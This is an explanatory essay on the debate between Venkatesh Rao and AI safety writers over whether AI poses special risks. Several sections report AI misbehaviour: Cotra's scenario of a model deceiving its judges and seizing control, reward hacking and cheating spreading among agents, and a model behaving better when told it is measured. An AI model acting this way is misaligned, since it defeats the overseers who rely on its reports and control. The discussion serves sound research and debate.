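# Replies from rationalists and AI safety writers to Venkatesh Rao's skepticism of AI risk

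## What did Rao argue, and where was he answered?

The blogger Venkatesh Rao argues that AI poses the same kinds of danger as other powerful technologies, and that any further fear of it rests on confused language. He made this case in an August 2022 essay, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. A few people who take AI risk seriously replied, mostly in comment threads. The two sides disagree about whether very capable machines could escape human control, and whether preventing that needs its own field of research. The existing field is called alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

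Rao has written online for nearly twenty years, first on the blog Ribbonfarm, now retired, and since then in the newsletter Contraptions. He writes in *EA Safety* (2026) that his readership has overlapped from the start with the rationalists. Their community grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias and began studying clear reasoning, and later AI risk. Scott Alexander, one of its best-known writers, once drew a map of the community and put Ribbonfarm in a corner with the label "postrationalist". Rao considers many members friends but rejects their foundational ideas.

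The rationalists' main forum is LessWrong, where members publish essays and comment on one another's. The Effective Altruism Forum serves an overlapping movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them rank AI among the world's most pressing problems.

Rao wrote about the subject before and after the essay. In a 2021 Twitter thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, he mocked believers in runaway machine intelligence. In *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026), he likens "AI panic" to the anxieties that accompanied early capitalism.

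### Ordinary fears and special ones

Rao begins with the dangers he does fear: drones could kill more efficiently than guns, a diagnostic program could misread X-rays, a bad software update could disable whole fleets of Teslas and cause pile-ups, and a trading algorithm could lose billions. He puts complaints about social media algorithms in the same class. He considers all of these ordinary engineering risks, which testing, regulation, repair and learning from accidents can handle, as with bridges or reactors. An ordinary risk in this sense can be of any size. His examples from other technologies include nuclear weapons, which he grants could end the world.

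Rao calls a fear of AI special if it comes from hyperanthropomorphic projection, his term for crediting AI with "super" versions of human traits that nobody has defined well. He states this division between special fears and other fears at the outset and does not argue for it.

Rao calls "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality", "self-awareness" and "general intelligence" pseudo-traits, and classes them as "philosophical nonsense", a phrase he credits to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He thinks most sentences about superintelligence are like "water is triangular", which is easy to read but means nothing. He still thinks the words point to something real, much as "dark matter" is a placeholder for something physicists do not yet understand. He also exempts philosophers such as Ned Block and Michael Bratman, who use "consciousness" and "intentionality" in narrower senses. He is criticizing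 informal talk about AI, which he says makes up about 90% of the popular discussion, though he does not explain how he got that figure.

Rao backs the label with an argument about extrapolation. In the board game Go, it makes sense to count how many moves ahead a player can see. By Rao's account, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players, worriers took its success as proof that "superintelligence" in general is a coherent idea. He replies that, by the same measure, a printed bus schedule is smarter than anyone who cannot memorize it, since it arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead before the pattern repeats. Go is also a closed world with nothing outside the board, and skill there need not carry over to a world where a player's understanding of the situation can be wrong. He objects in the same way to counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

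Rao argues that people stretch the word "intention" in a similar way. A thermostat set to 68°F has a very simple intention, which its owner can align with their own by turning the dial. People then apply the same word to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and to godlike minds with goals beyond human understanding. Rao thinks nobody has shown that the word still means anything in those cases. These arguments count against inferring general superiority from one rising number, but they leave open whether someone could define and measure general ability in another way.

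### Experience as a precondition

Rao replaces the pseudo-traits with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that there is something it is like to be a bat. Nagel meant what being a bat is like for the bat, not what a human would feel hanging upside down in a cave. Rao shortens "something it is like to be" to SIILTBness, which an entity has if it has a coherent experience. He adds his own claim that SIILTBness is what people are trying to describe with all the pseudo-trait words.

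Rao argues that a special fear of an AI makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that AI and its experience is a "super" version of human experience. He describes this "super" version as an "enhanced entanglement with reality" along one or more of the pseudo-trait dimensions. He says worriers argue almost entirely about the "super" part and never establish that the AI has experiences.

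He then reconstructs how he thinks they reach their conclusion:

1. They start from intelligence and skip the question of experience.
2. They project intelligence into the future from some metric, such as moves ahead or the size of a network, and assume that sentience and the rest will rise alongside it.
3. They give the resulting bundle a name, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "superintelligence", and in doing so slip an experiencing subject back in.
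4. They reason about how this subject would behave, and declare it a new class of threat with alignment as the remedy.

Rao offers this as a suspicion about what goes on unconsciously in sincere worriers. He names no AI safety writer who reasons this way.

The essay depends on the link between danger and experience, but Rao only says that he will "posit" the two conditions as reasonable necessary ones. The closest he comes to defending them is citing Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the color blue. A color is not the sort of thing that could be intelligent, and Rao thinks the same is true of anything without experience.

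### The salamander

Rao thinks that computation as we now understand it probably cannot produce experience. To give his opponents the best case he can, he accepts Strong AI for the sake of argument, roughly the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. He also assumes, "without justification or argument", that every animal more complex than a salamander has experience, though the exact cutoff does not matter to him.

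His thought experiment is a version of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship stays the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Take a living salamander, S, and replace its neurons little by little with silicon circuits that do the same work. The process ends with a robot salamander, A. Then build a second robot, B, with the same kind of silicon brain, but all at once. A and B behave alike. Rao lists four accounts of what has happened:

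- The process slowly killed S and left two "zombies", the philosophers' word for things that behave like conscious creatures and experience nothing.
- A has experience, and its twin B is a zombie.
- B has experience too, and S has come to know in full what it is like to be B.
- Experience emerged in A during the replacement, and S came to share it, while B remains a zombie.

Rao finds none of the four satisfying or obviously true. Someone who insists that only living tissue can have experience must say that experience vanishes or appears somewhere along the way, for reasons unrelated to what the circuits do. Rao can think of no good reason why that must happen or why it cannot. The thought experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that people who already accept Strong AI can sensibly discuss the possibility of machine experience.

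Rao chose a salamander because its brain is neither "super" nor "general". He assumes it has experience anyway, and concludes that experience cannot depend on a high level of intelligence. He therefore writes that whatever separates the AI of his day from a salamander has nothing to do with transistors or computing power.

### Internet data and robot bodies

Rao argues that current AI lacks a world. He calls an experience worldlike when it has enough structure for a mind to separate itself from the world and model both. He holds that there is something it is like to be you, a property he calls SIILTBness, exactly to the extent that your experience is worldlike. He stipulates that the world exists.

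Rao draws the rest from infancy. William James wrote that a baby faces a "blooming, buzzing confusion". As it grows up, the child sorts its perceptions into self and not-self, maps both, and comes to recognize other minds. Rao thinks this works because the world has a structure to discover. Objects within reach are fully three-dimensional, because the child can explore them with its hands and mouth. Farther off, the view changes predictably as the child moves, and the night sky is effectively flat. His evidence for what the child's mind ends up containing is his own case, which he calls "n=1".

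He then turns to two OpenAI systems, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. (ChatGPT came out about three months later.) Both learned from material scraped from the internet, which Rao says "isn't about anything" in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. He calls it a junk-heap of recorded sensations, mixed with text by people the model has not yet learned to model. He argues that a system cannot arrive at a self and a world by learning from this material, so there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3.

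Rao allows that such a model might have something like a dream, with a sense of time that comes from the order of its training data but no space, distance or body. That might even make it dangerous in the way a psychotic person with a brick is dangerous. He counts this as a "sub" mind, well short of a "super" one.

Rao's account of how infants come to experience a world is a speculative argument, but his premise about internet data is closer to an assertion. He asks whether the data could resolve into a self, a world and other minds, and replies that "the answer is clearly no". This premise is the step in the essay most open to evidence, because researchers can test what a language model has learned about the world from text, even though nobody knows how to test whether it has experiences.

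Rao thinks an AI with a body might get further. He names two features that today's language models lack: situatedness, which means having a location and a boundary in space and time, and embodiment, which means being made of matter that one acts to protect. He considers these partly sufficient for experience, and he treats robots as one way among others to get there. His main existing candidate, AlphaGo Zero, has no robot body. It began by playing random games against itself, and he is willing to believe that it had a very limited worldlike experience, with a sense of time and something that at least resembled a self.

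From there he sketches how someone might build the AI that worriers fear. They would feed it vast amounts of data with the structure of sensory experience, so that a self can form, then turn every dial up and wait for it to become "superevil", or at least "superindifferent" to humans. Rao grants that there might then be an alignment problem that is coherent and different enough from ordinary engineering to deserve special attention. He thinks getting to that point is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. The essay contains no calculation behind this estimate, but he explained more of his reasons afterwards in the comments.

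### Stored time instead of superior intelligence

Rao had already proposed a different way to think about AI in *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, a newsletter essay from May 2021. He suggested calling it "Artificial Time," a store of digested experience, far more than anyone could live through, that people can attach to their own minds. His example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who grew up with chess programs and is therefore perhaps 200 years old in chess experience (a number Rao admits he made up). In the 2022 essay, he adds that this model raises no unusual fears and that it may also be philosophical nonsense, though of a different kind.

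### Where the replies appeared

The discussion took place in four spots, two of them on LessWrong:

- **The LessWrong linkpost.** A linkpost is a forum post that mainly links to an article elsewhere so that members can discuss it. A user called PointlessOne put up this one, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), on August 21, and it has 17 comments.
- **The Effective Altruism Forum linkpost.** Another reader shared the essay there a few days later, and a short exchange followed.
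- **A full post on LessWrong.** The user ukc10014 wrote *Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'*, a point-by-point reply at essay length. It was the user's first post on the site.
- **The essay's own comment section.** Only paying subscribers could write there, so one of them copied over a question from a LessWrong user who had no subscription. This is where Rao answered his critics.

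## Does the case for AI risk depend on machine experience or exaggerated human traits?

The most common reply to Rao was that the case for AI risk includes no claim about machine experience. One LessWrong reader stopped reading the essay partway through because it dwelt on consciousness, which the reader said has "very little to do with AI fears as commonly described on LessWrong". Rao had assumed, without arguing for it, that a special fear of AI requires machine experience. If people can state the fear without mentioning experience, he needs to defend that assumption.

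Another reader guessed, with low confidence, that Rao's unstated defense is that only something with experience can act effectively in the world. If so, part of the dispute is factual, because anyone can observe how effectively a machine acts.

### The argument from search

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum denied that fears of AI rest on pseudo-traits, arguing that enough brute-force search is dangerous by itself, even if the computer has no feelings or wishes. The commenter's example is a computer with an absurdly large budget of 10^100,000 arithmetic operations, which it uses to search through designs for industrial robots. It simulates what each design would do to the present world and keeps the one whose effects come closest to a target. The chosen design would be extremely good at hitting the target and also good at convincing people to build the robots, since a design that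 nobody builds achieves nothing.

The commenter gives evolution as a real-world example, since it has no mind but still produces viruses that kill many people. Viruses are unlikely to kill everyone, because evolution selects them for copying themselves. The commenter thinks virus evolution would kill all of humanity within months if it lacked that restraint and ran a thousand times faster.

Nobody can run 10^100,000 operations, which is why the commenter thinks intelligence matters. On this account, intelligence is whatever shrinks the search, measured in bits. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in 2^40 meets the target. Blind trial then takes up to about 10^12 attempts, or 35 years at a thousand per second. Each bit of guidance halves the number of candidates. Twenty bits, perhaps from some physics that rules out all but one design in a million, leave 2^20 candidates, which take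 about 17 minutes to try. One can compare two systems this way without asking what it is like to be either of them. The commenter thought the AI of 2022 was not very intelligent by this measure, and that it might take something other than deep learning to change that.

The argument shows that a process without experience can be catastrophic, but Rao had already granted this when he put nuclear weapons among the ordinary dangers. The robot design that talks people into building it goes beyond those dangers, because there the search has to overcome human resistance. But the example assumes that the computer has a perfect simulation of the world, so its picture of the world cannot be wrong, as in Rao's example of Go. Evolution doesn't need a simulation because it tests every candidate in the world itself, which takes a long time. A machine without a perfect simulation or that much time has to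 learn a usable picture of the world from somewhere.

The measure in bits also applies to only one search at a time. Guidance worth 20 bits in chess may be worth nothing in drug design. The commenter's definition is exact, but it does not by itself define a general kind of intelligence.

### Two training stories from 2022

ukc10014 relied on two accounts of how existing training methods could produce a dangerous planner. Both date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and both are now best read as history.

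The first is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do from a desk with a computer. Magma uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, here mostly from human judges. The story then runs as follows:

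1. Training on many hard tasks gives Alex a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make long, inventive plans.
2. That understanding extends to Alex's own position. It can work out that it is a machine learning model, how Magma trains it and what its judges like. Cotra calls this situational awareness.
3. The judges make mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher score than honesty. Training therefore favors a model that looks safe at all times and deceives when deception pays.
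4. Magma releases many copies, which speed up research until people can no longer follow what the copies are doing. Seizing control now serves Alex better than pleasing people, whether it is after reward or something else.

If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it with a low score, Cotra would expect the model to learn to be patient. Cotra argued that takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race ahead, this way of training keeps working as models grow, and they take only basic precautions against takeover. Cotra also called the story very unlikely to come true exactly as written.

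The second account covers similar ground in more technical language. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define their terms by what a system does. A system has goals if it regularly chooses actions by forecasting their results and favoring some results over others. Situational awareness is a skill that researchers can test through behavior, and they warn readers not to confuse it with awareness in the philosopher's sense. In their own test, a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about matters such as its architecture and training. (ukc10014 worked from an earlier version of the paper and credits it to Richard Ngo.)

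They also collect small failures that had already happened. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, and it learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring by hovering between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like it was grabbing the ball. In another, an agent needed keys to open boxes and trained in levels where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to levels with more keys than boxes, it kept skillfully collecting keys it had no use for. Better skills do not fix this kind of failure, because the agent was already competent but was pursuing the wrong thing.

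ukc10014 found nothing in either account that depends on sentience, and no case of a single human trait turned up until it became "superintelligence". That is a fair answer to the charge of hyperanthropomorphism. A suspicious reader can point out that the model has a person's name and that Cotra writes of what it understands, but one can restate each such phrase as a claim about training and behavior.

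The accounts are weaker against Rao's other charge, that such a model has no world. Cotra assumed the broad understanding in step 1 and said the post would not defend the assumption that the training method scales that far. ukc10014 conceded that the predicted failures, if visible at all, existed only in early form in toy settings. ukc10014 also allowed that an AI without an accurate, physically grounded picture of the world might face obstacles it could not overcome, though it could still "break things" in trying.

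Rao's suspicion also has some support within the field. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment that was not about Rao, the researcher Eric Drexler wrote that models of rational agents are anthropomorphic because people invented them as idealized versions of human actors. Drexler thinks AI safety has neglected very different ways of organizing intelligence. Cotra mentions one of these, Drexler's proposal for many specialized AI services, but leaves it out of the story for simplicity. The single planner with lasting aims is therefore one design among several. Companies might build it anyway, since a planner that can run long projects is worth a lot of money.

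### Chess, politics and the bus timetable

Some LessWrong commenters challenged Rao's doubts about general ability. One asked why a machine can be better than any human at chess but not at "worldly games like politics, war, or conquest".

Rao's point about closed worlds begins to answer the question, since chess is a closed world and politics is not. The commenter did not address this point. The question is still hard for Rao, though, because some games fall between chess and politics. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and often betray them, so they have to judge what others intend. Ngo and colleagues list it among the games where neural networks had reached human level by 2022. Diplomacy has fixed rules, unlike a real war, but anyone who thinks machines must stop somewhere between the two should be able to say where.

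Another commenter made that complaint directly, asking whether one program could play superb chess, drive a million miles without an accident, prove the Riemann hypothesis (then the most famous open problem in mathematics), and build a billion-dollar startup. The commenter objected that Rao, like many philosophical critics of superintelligence, never says which of these is out of reach. People using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but no single system has done everything on the list.

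The same commenter argued that a machine could do well at chess, designing a Mars rover and writing a novel without a separate built-in module for each, because a few simple principles apply to all three. These include Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) and updating probabilities as evidence comes in. The human brain is some evidence for this, since evolution did not prepare it for rovers or novels.

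The commenter's extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every explanation of its observations expressible as a computer program. It halves the weight it gives a program for each additional bit of length, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs infinite computing power, but it precisely defines an agent that would do well at nearly anything. Rao had asked someone to establish that "general" intelligence is a coherent idea, and AIXI does much to show that it is.

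AIXI is an awkward example to use against Rao, though. It is a general agent that cannot exist, and it exchanges signals with its environment from outside and has no body there that anything could damage, so in his terms it is neither situated nor embodied. The commenter's other example, the brain, is both, and it developed in exactly the conditions Rao thinks matter.

A commenter replied to Rao's joke about the bus timetable that if roadworks next Monday force a diversion, the schedule is suddenly very wrong and cannot correct its predictions. This doesn't refute Rao, who was making fun of counting moves ahead, but it supplies a better measure, which is whether a system detects that its predictions have failed and changes them. This ability varies along a continuous scale and can be assessed without reference to sentience. A thermostat has it to a very small degree, since it responds when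 the room cools but will go on calling for heat from a broken furnace. A driver who finds the road closed and works out another route has it to a much greater degree.

### From thermostats to general agents

Rao's sharpest point about language was that nobody has shown that "intention" means the same thing for a thermostat and a godlike machine. The definition of a goal from Ngo and colleagues answers this fairly well. A thermostat has no goal under their definition, because it reacts to the current temperature and forecasts nothing. Their example of a system that can have one is PlaNet, a 2018 agent that learned to predict the results of its actions and the reward that would follow. Before each move, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and refines its plan toward the sequences that score best. "Goal" would mean the same thing for a system that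 planned the takeover of a company, though that system would forecast and influence far more of the world.

The definition doesn't establish that any general system fits it. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks plan like this internally when nobody has built planning into them. Similarly, "intelligence" is well defined as bits of guidance for each search, but nobody in these threads showed that a machine that shortens one search will also shorten the next.

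Rao's critics showed that these words can have a definite meaning, and to that extent his charge of nonsense fails. But they assumed that machines trained by the methods of 2022 would come to fit the descriptions. Rao doubted this because of his claim about internet data.

### Testing the claim about internet data

Rao wrote that material scraped from the internet cannot give a model the kind of experience that would fuel "'super' agent-like behaviors of any sort". A LessWrong commenter objected at the time that the internet is full of webcams, satellites and seismographs, including some on Mars, so a network connected to it could sense more of the world than any person can. The commenter was right about the internet, but GPT-3 learned from stored text and had no live feed from these devices. A better objection is that the text records what people saw and did, and a model might learn a good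 deal about the world from it, though in 2022 nobody knew how much.

A later test, ARC-AGI-3, comes close to measuring the ability that the timetable lacks. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. At launch, humans could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The games are still closed worlds, like Go, but a player who starts without the rules will form wrong ideas about them and must correct those ideas to win. The gap between map and territory that Rao found missing from Go is therefore present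 on a small scale.

Rao could reasonably reply that the models of 2026 learn from more than the internet. Developers also train them by trial and error in software environments. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes reinforcement learning from long and varied sequences of interaction. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the developer Z.ai trained the model's successor, GLM-5.3, in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces where it attempts assigned tasks. Rao could say that these workspaces now give language models the kind of limited worldlike experience that the Go board gave AlphaGo Zero, the one system he had been willing to credit with it.

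This defense preserves the narrow claim about internet text but removes most of the reassurance people could take from it, because companies can add what is missing with software, at scale and without a robot. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter anticipated this in 2022, noting that researchers were already training AIs in virtual worlds such as Minecraft and asking whether that was "situated and embodied enough".

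A finding from October 2026 bears on whether such models can also represent themselves, which Rao considered part of having a world. While reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model occasionally reasoned that its developers might train on its present output (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). For example, it might reason that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model came to reason more elaborately about what would earn reward.

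In those transcripts, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it took to be its developers'. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning would let a model with bad goals keep them by behaving well in training. Cotra imagined something similar in the story about Alex. The evidence is much weaker than the story, because the behavior is occasional and the model may partly be repeating years of online discussion about this possibility.

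*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user peralice, describes a small experiment on a different model that measured actions as well as words. Given a task that tempts a model to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and this comparison covers only one environment. Still, Fable 5.2 behaved better when told that its behavior was being measured, as one would expect from Cotra's account.

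These results don't show whether there is something it is like to be GLM-5.3 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but they make Rao's position difficult either way. If the models have no experience, then a machine can learn unfamiliar rules, pursue a task and take its own training into account without it, and it is hard to see why people should fear a machine only if it has experience. If the models do have some experience, they got it without a robot body, from internet data and practice in software. Rao could still hold that such abilities fall well short of anything "super", or that engineers can manage them as they manage other dangerous machines.

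## Would a capable AI be only an ordinary engineering risk?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong, was willing to grant Rao's point about bodies. If a powerful AI has to learn in a robot body, he wrote under the linkpost, then people will sooner or later train one that way. He thought the core arguments for worrying would still hold, because learning in a body would not stop an AI from crushing humanity or from wanting to. The body would not limit the number of copies either. Byrnes suggested that such an AI could copy its mind into a simulated robot in virtual reality, after which more copies would need only more computers.

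He then drafted a question for Rao, which a subscriber copied into the essay's comment section. Suppose researchers do train AIs with robot bodies, and the results can understand what is going on, make plans, change them when they fail and invent technology. Byrnes asked which of these Rao believed:

- Nobody will ever make AI that way.
- Such an AI definitely won't want to crush humanity.
- Such an AI definitely won't be able to.

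Byrnes rejected all three. He replied that "never" is a very long time, and that nobody can count on what the AI will want because nobody has solved alignment. He expected engineers eventually to run essentially the same algorithms as the brain of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his quickness, but 100 times faster. Such machines could copy themselves instantly, until there were billions of them with different skills and experiences. This scenario avoids the dispute about internet data because it assumes the kind of training Rao thinks matters.

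Rao agreed that "forever" is a long time, though he thought the route through robot bodies involved many very unlikely developments. His main answer was that any AI with full experience, gained by being situated and embodied, would "automatically" have properties that make it a normal engineering risk, but he did not say what those properties are. At most, he thought, people would face something like "aligning" with sharks or the COVID-19 virus.

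Rao explained why he thinks more computing power would not make AI more than an ordinary engineering risk. He thinks worriers assume it increases every kind of agency at once, until an AI is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond viruses. He added that humans were not doing well against viruses. In his view, the hard part is dealing with the world, and an agent with 100 times a human's computing power would not be 100 times as good at that. He thinks ability levels off and humans are already close to the limit, which may be partly why evolution has produced nothing smarter. He called talk of "instant self-replication" hand-waving, because machines cannot spread through the matter of the universe the way bacteria spread in a petri dish.

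In the essay, Rao had allowed that an embodied AI with every dial turned up might pose a special problem. This is consistent with his answer to Byrnes only if nobody can turn the dials up very far, so much of his case now depends on the claim that humans are near the upper limit.

### How much would more computing power add?

Rao gave no formula for this saturation claim. Here is a simple curve, invented purely as an illustration:

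ability = c / (c + 1/9)

Here c is computing power, set to 1 for a human, and ability has a ceiling of 1. A human scores 0.9, and an agent with 100 times the computing power scores about 0.999, only 1.11 times as much. If the world works like this, greater computing power alone is no reason to fear a machine.

But the result depends on where humans are on the curve. With 9 in place of 1/9, a human is at 10% of the ceiling, and the same hundredfold increase multiplies ability by about 9. So someone worried about AI can agree with Rao that ability levels off and still expect machines far more capable than people. Rao's evidence that humans are near the top is that evolution stopped at about our level, but evolution had to make brains that fit through a birth canal and run on the food a body can find, and data centers have neither limit.

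Runaway improvement in AI would require AI systems to do AI research, so their performance at such research is a partial test of whether it could happen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The models had never seen the human technique, which lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique produced.

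That is evidence against imminent runaway self-improvement, and it supports Rao's view that computing power doesn't turn easily into results. It can't show whether there is a ceiling just above human ability, because the models performed well below the human researchers.

A later estimate points to faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, put Anthropic's current rate of progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems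 build better AI systems.)

Both findings can be right, because Epoch AI asked models to come up with an original idea on their own, while METR looked at a company where people and models work together. METR's finding is some evidence against Rao's ceiling in AI research, but his claim was about acting in the world at large, which neither study measured.

### Speed and copies

The curve describes one agent and ignores how fast it works or how many copies of it exist. A LessWrong member argued in reply to Rao that an AI gets speed, single-mindedness and the ability to coordinate with perfect replicas "for free", apart from any advantage in planning. The commenter's example was taking over the US government. On this view, an ordinary person is held back less by a lack of intelligence than by the difficulty of organizing enough other people without getting arrested. An AI, the commenter wrote,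 "can just fork()", the programming term for a running program duplicating itself.

An AI exactly as able as one person could still do 100,000 years of human thinking in one year if it ran as 1,000 copies, each 100 times faster than a person.

Rao's remark that reality is more powerful than computation suggests the reply that a lot of work consists of waiting. If half of a project is waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people's decisions, an agent that does the other half 100 times faster still needs just over half the original time. Extra copies of the agent don't make a delivery arrive sooner. Speed and extra copies therefore help most in software, where there is little to wait for, and much less in building a factory.

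Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so Byrnes's "billions" no longer sounds far-fetched as a count. But that figure is an upper bound, and it assumes that the agents run on cheap models, which are far less capable than von Neumann.

It is less clear that the copies would work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. The agents worked on programming problems, some of which had a faulty automated test. They were told not to get around the test and could report the fault instead. Most of the experiments used a single model, so they come fairly close to the situation the commenter described.

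In one team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) lists some limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. One of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after a planted cheat, and warnings from agents that followed the rules limited its spread.

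These results support only part of the commenter's claim that copies coordinate without effort. Bad behavior spread quickly without any agent organizing it. But the agents in the networks did not all act together, since most still followed the rules and some warned the others.

An experiment at Google DeepMind had a similar outcome. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 100 agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a way to fool the grader. The trick spread in 27 minutes, although the agents had been told not to cheat. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Agents that shared a lasting goal might cooperate more reliably, but neither experiment tested that.

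### Sabotage with existing methods

The commenter also described a catastrophe that requires no superhuman intelligence, in which many copies of an AI do what human hackers already do, but faster, and disable most of the world's computers. The commenter meant this as a strong lower bound on the harm, for people who find talk of new weapons too much like science fiction.

Rao answered that everything specific in the scenario was well within the history of normal engineering risk management. He saw it as a natural extension of learning to deal with reactor meltdowns or toxic chemical leaks, thought it needed no special theory of alignment, and considered further debate largely futile. He held the same view a year later. *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways* (Bownds, 2023) quotes him comparing AI risk to the risk of submersibles imploding. He was writing about the Titan, a submersible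 whose maker had taken design risks to cut costs.

The commenter thought the comparison with meltdowns failed for three reasons:

1. **No regulator treats the danger as real.** Governments know that reactors can melt down and regulate them accordingly. The commenter saw nothing similar for AI in 2022, and thought any rules would have to reach everyone with enough computing hardware. Meta's research lab FAIR, for example, would probably release such a system to the public, as it did with its other research.
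2. **Failure may be irreversible.** After a meltdown humanity survives, and people can change their designs or close the plants. Nobody could "just" write an incident report after losing most of the world's computers, and a more capable AI could do something worse.
3. **The technical problem is hard, and competition leaves little time for it.** The commenter wrote that current ways of building AI lead to about ten different kinds of failure by default. A company that understood this would probably not have enough of a lead to redo its training before a competitor released something dangerous.

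Some evidence about the opening stage of the scenario appeared four years later. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, and they cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier.

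So far, this supports Rao's claim that normal risk management can handle the sabotage scenario. It also supports the commenter's premise, because the attackers gained an advantage just by doing familiar things faster and on a larger scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly blaming vulnerabilities that organizations had "tolerated for far too long". Fixes only help organizations that apply them, and many had not. People also directed these attacks, so they are poor evidence about an AI pursuing its own aims.

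The commenter's first point is weaker now than in 2022. In June 2026, according to Martin, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defense within months. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that advanced AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". So governments do recognize this part of the danger. Controlling who has the technology is harder, and the NCSC named "cheap, capable open models" as one reason attacks had become so affordable.

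### Bridges, thermostats and trading floors

Rao's argument depends on AI being like the other technologies on his list, but ukc10014 argues that those technologies have little in common. Bridges mostly fail one at a time. Thermostats and traditional car steering are simple feedback devices whose failures lead to recalls and lawsuits, but a bad software update to a fleet of Teslas could hurt people in many countries at once. People use nuclear weapons and drones against other people and choose the targets themselves.

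ukc10014 thinks that experts understand most of these dangers well, that the damage usually stays in one area, and that none involves software that actively tries to deceive or defeat its users. Reactors fit this description too, since a meltdown happens at a known site and the authorities can evacuate the surrounding area.

Drawing on 18 years of work in financial markets, ukc10014 compares AI to finance and finds the closest parallel in trading algorithms. Even senior managers often can't see how a trading firm reaches its decisions. Contracts tie firms together across the world, so a failure at one can cause damage somewhere unexpected, at once or much later. Outsiders bear much of the loss, as they did after the 2008 crisis. Traders also have reasons to work around the rules, because their bonuses depend on numbers they can raise without doing what the numbers are supposed to measure.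 ukc10014 expects competition to push companies into deploying AI widely, in networks of similar systems, where all of these problems could recur.

ukc10014's comparison shows that people handle some ordinary dangers badly, but it doesn't refute Rao by itself. He had already listed trading losses among the ordinary dangers, and after 2008 governments wrote new rules and the markets carried on.

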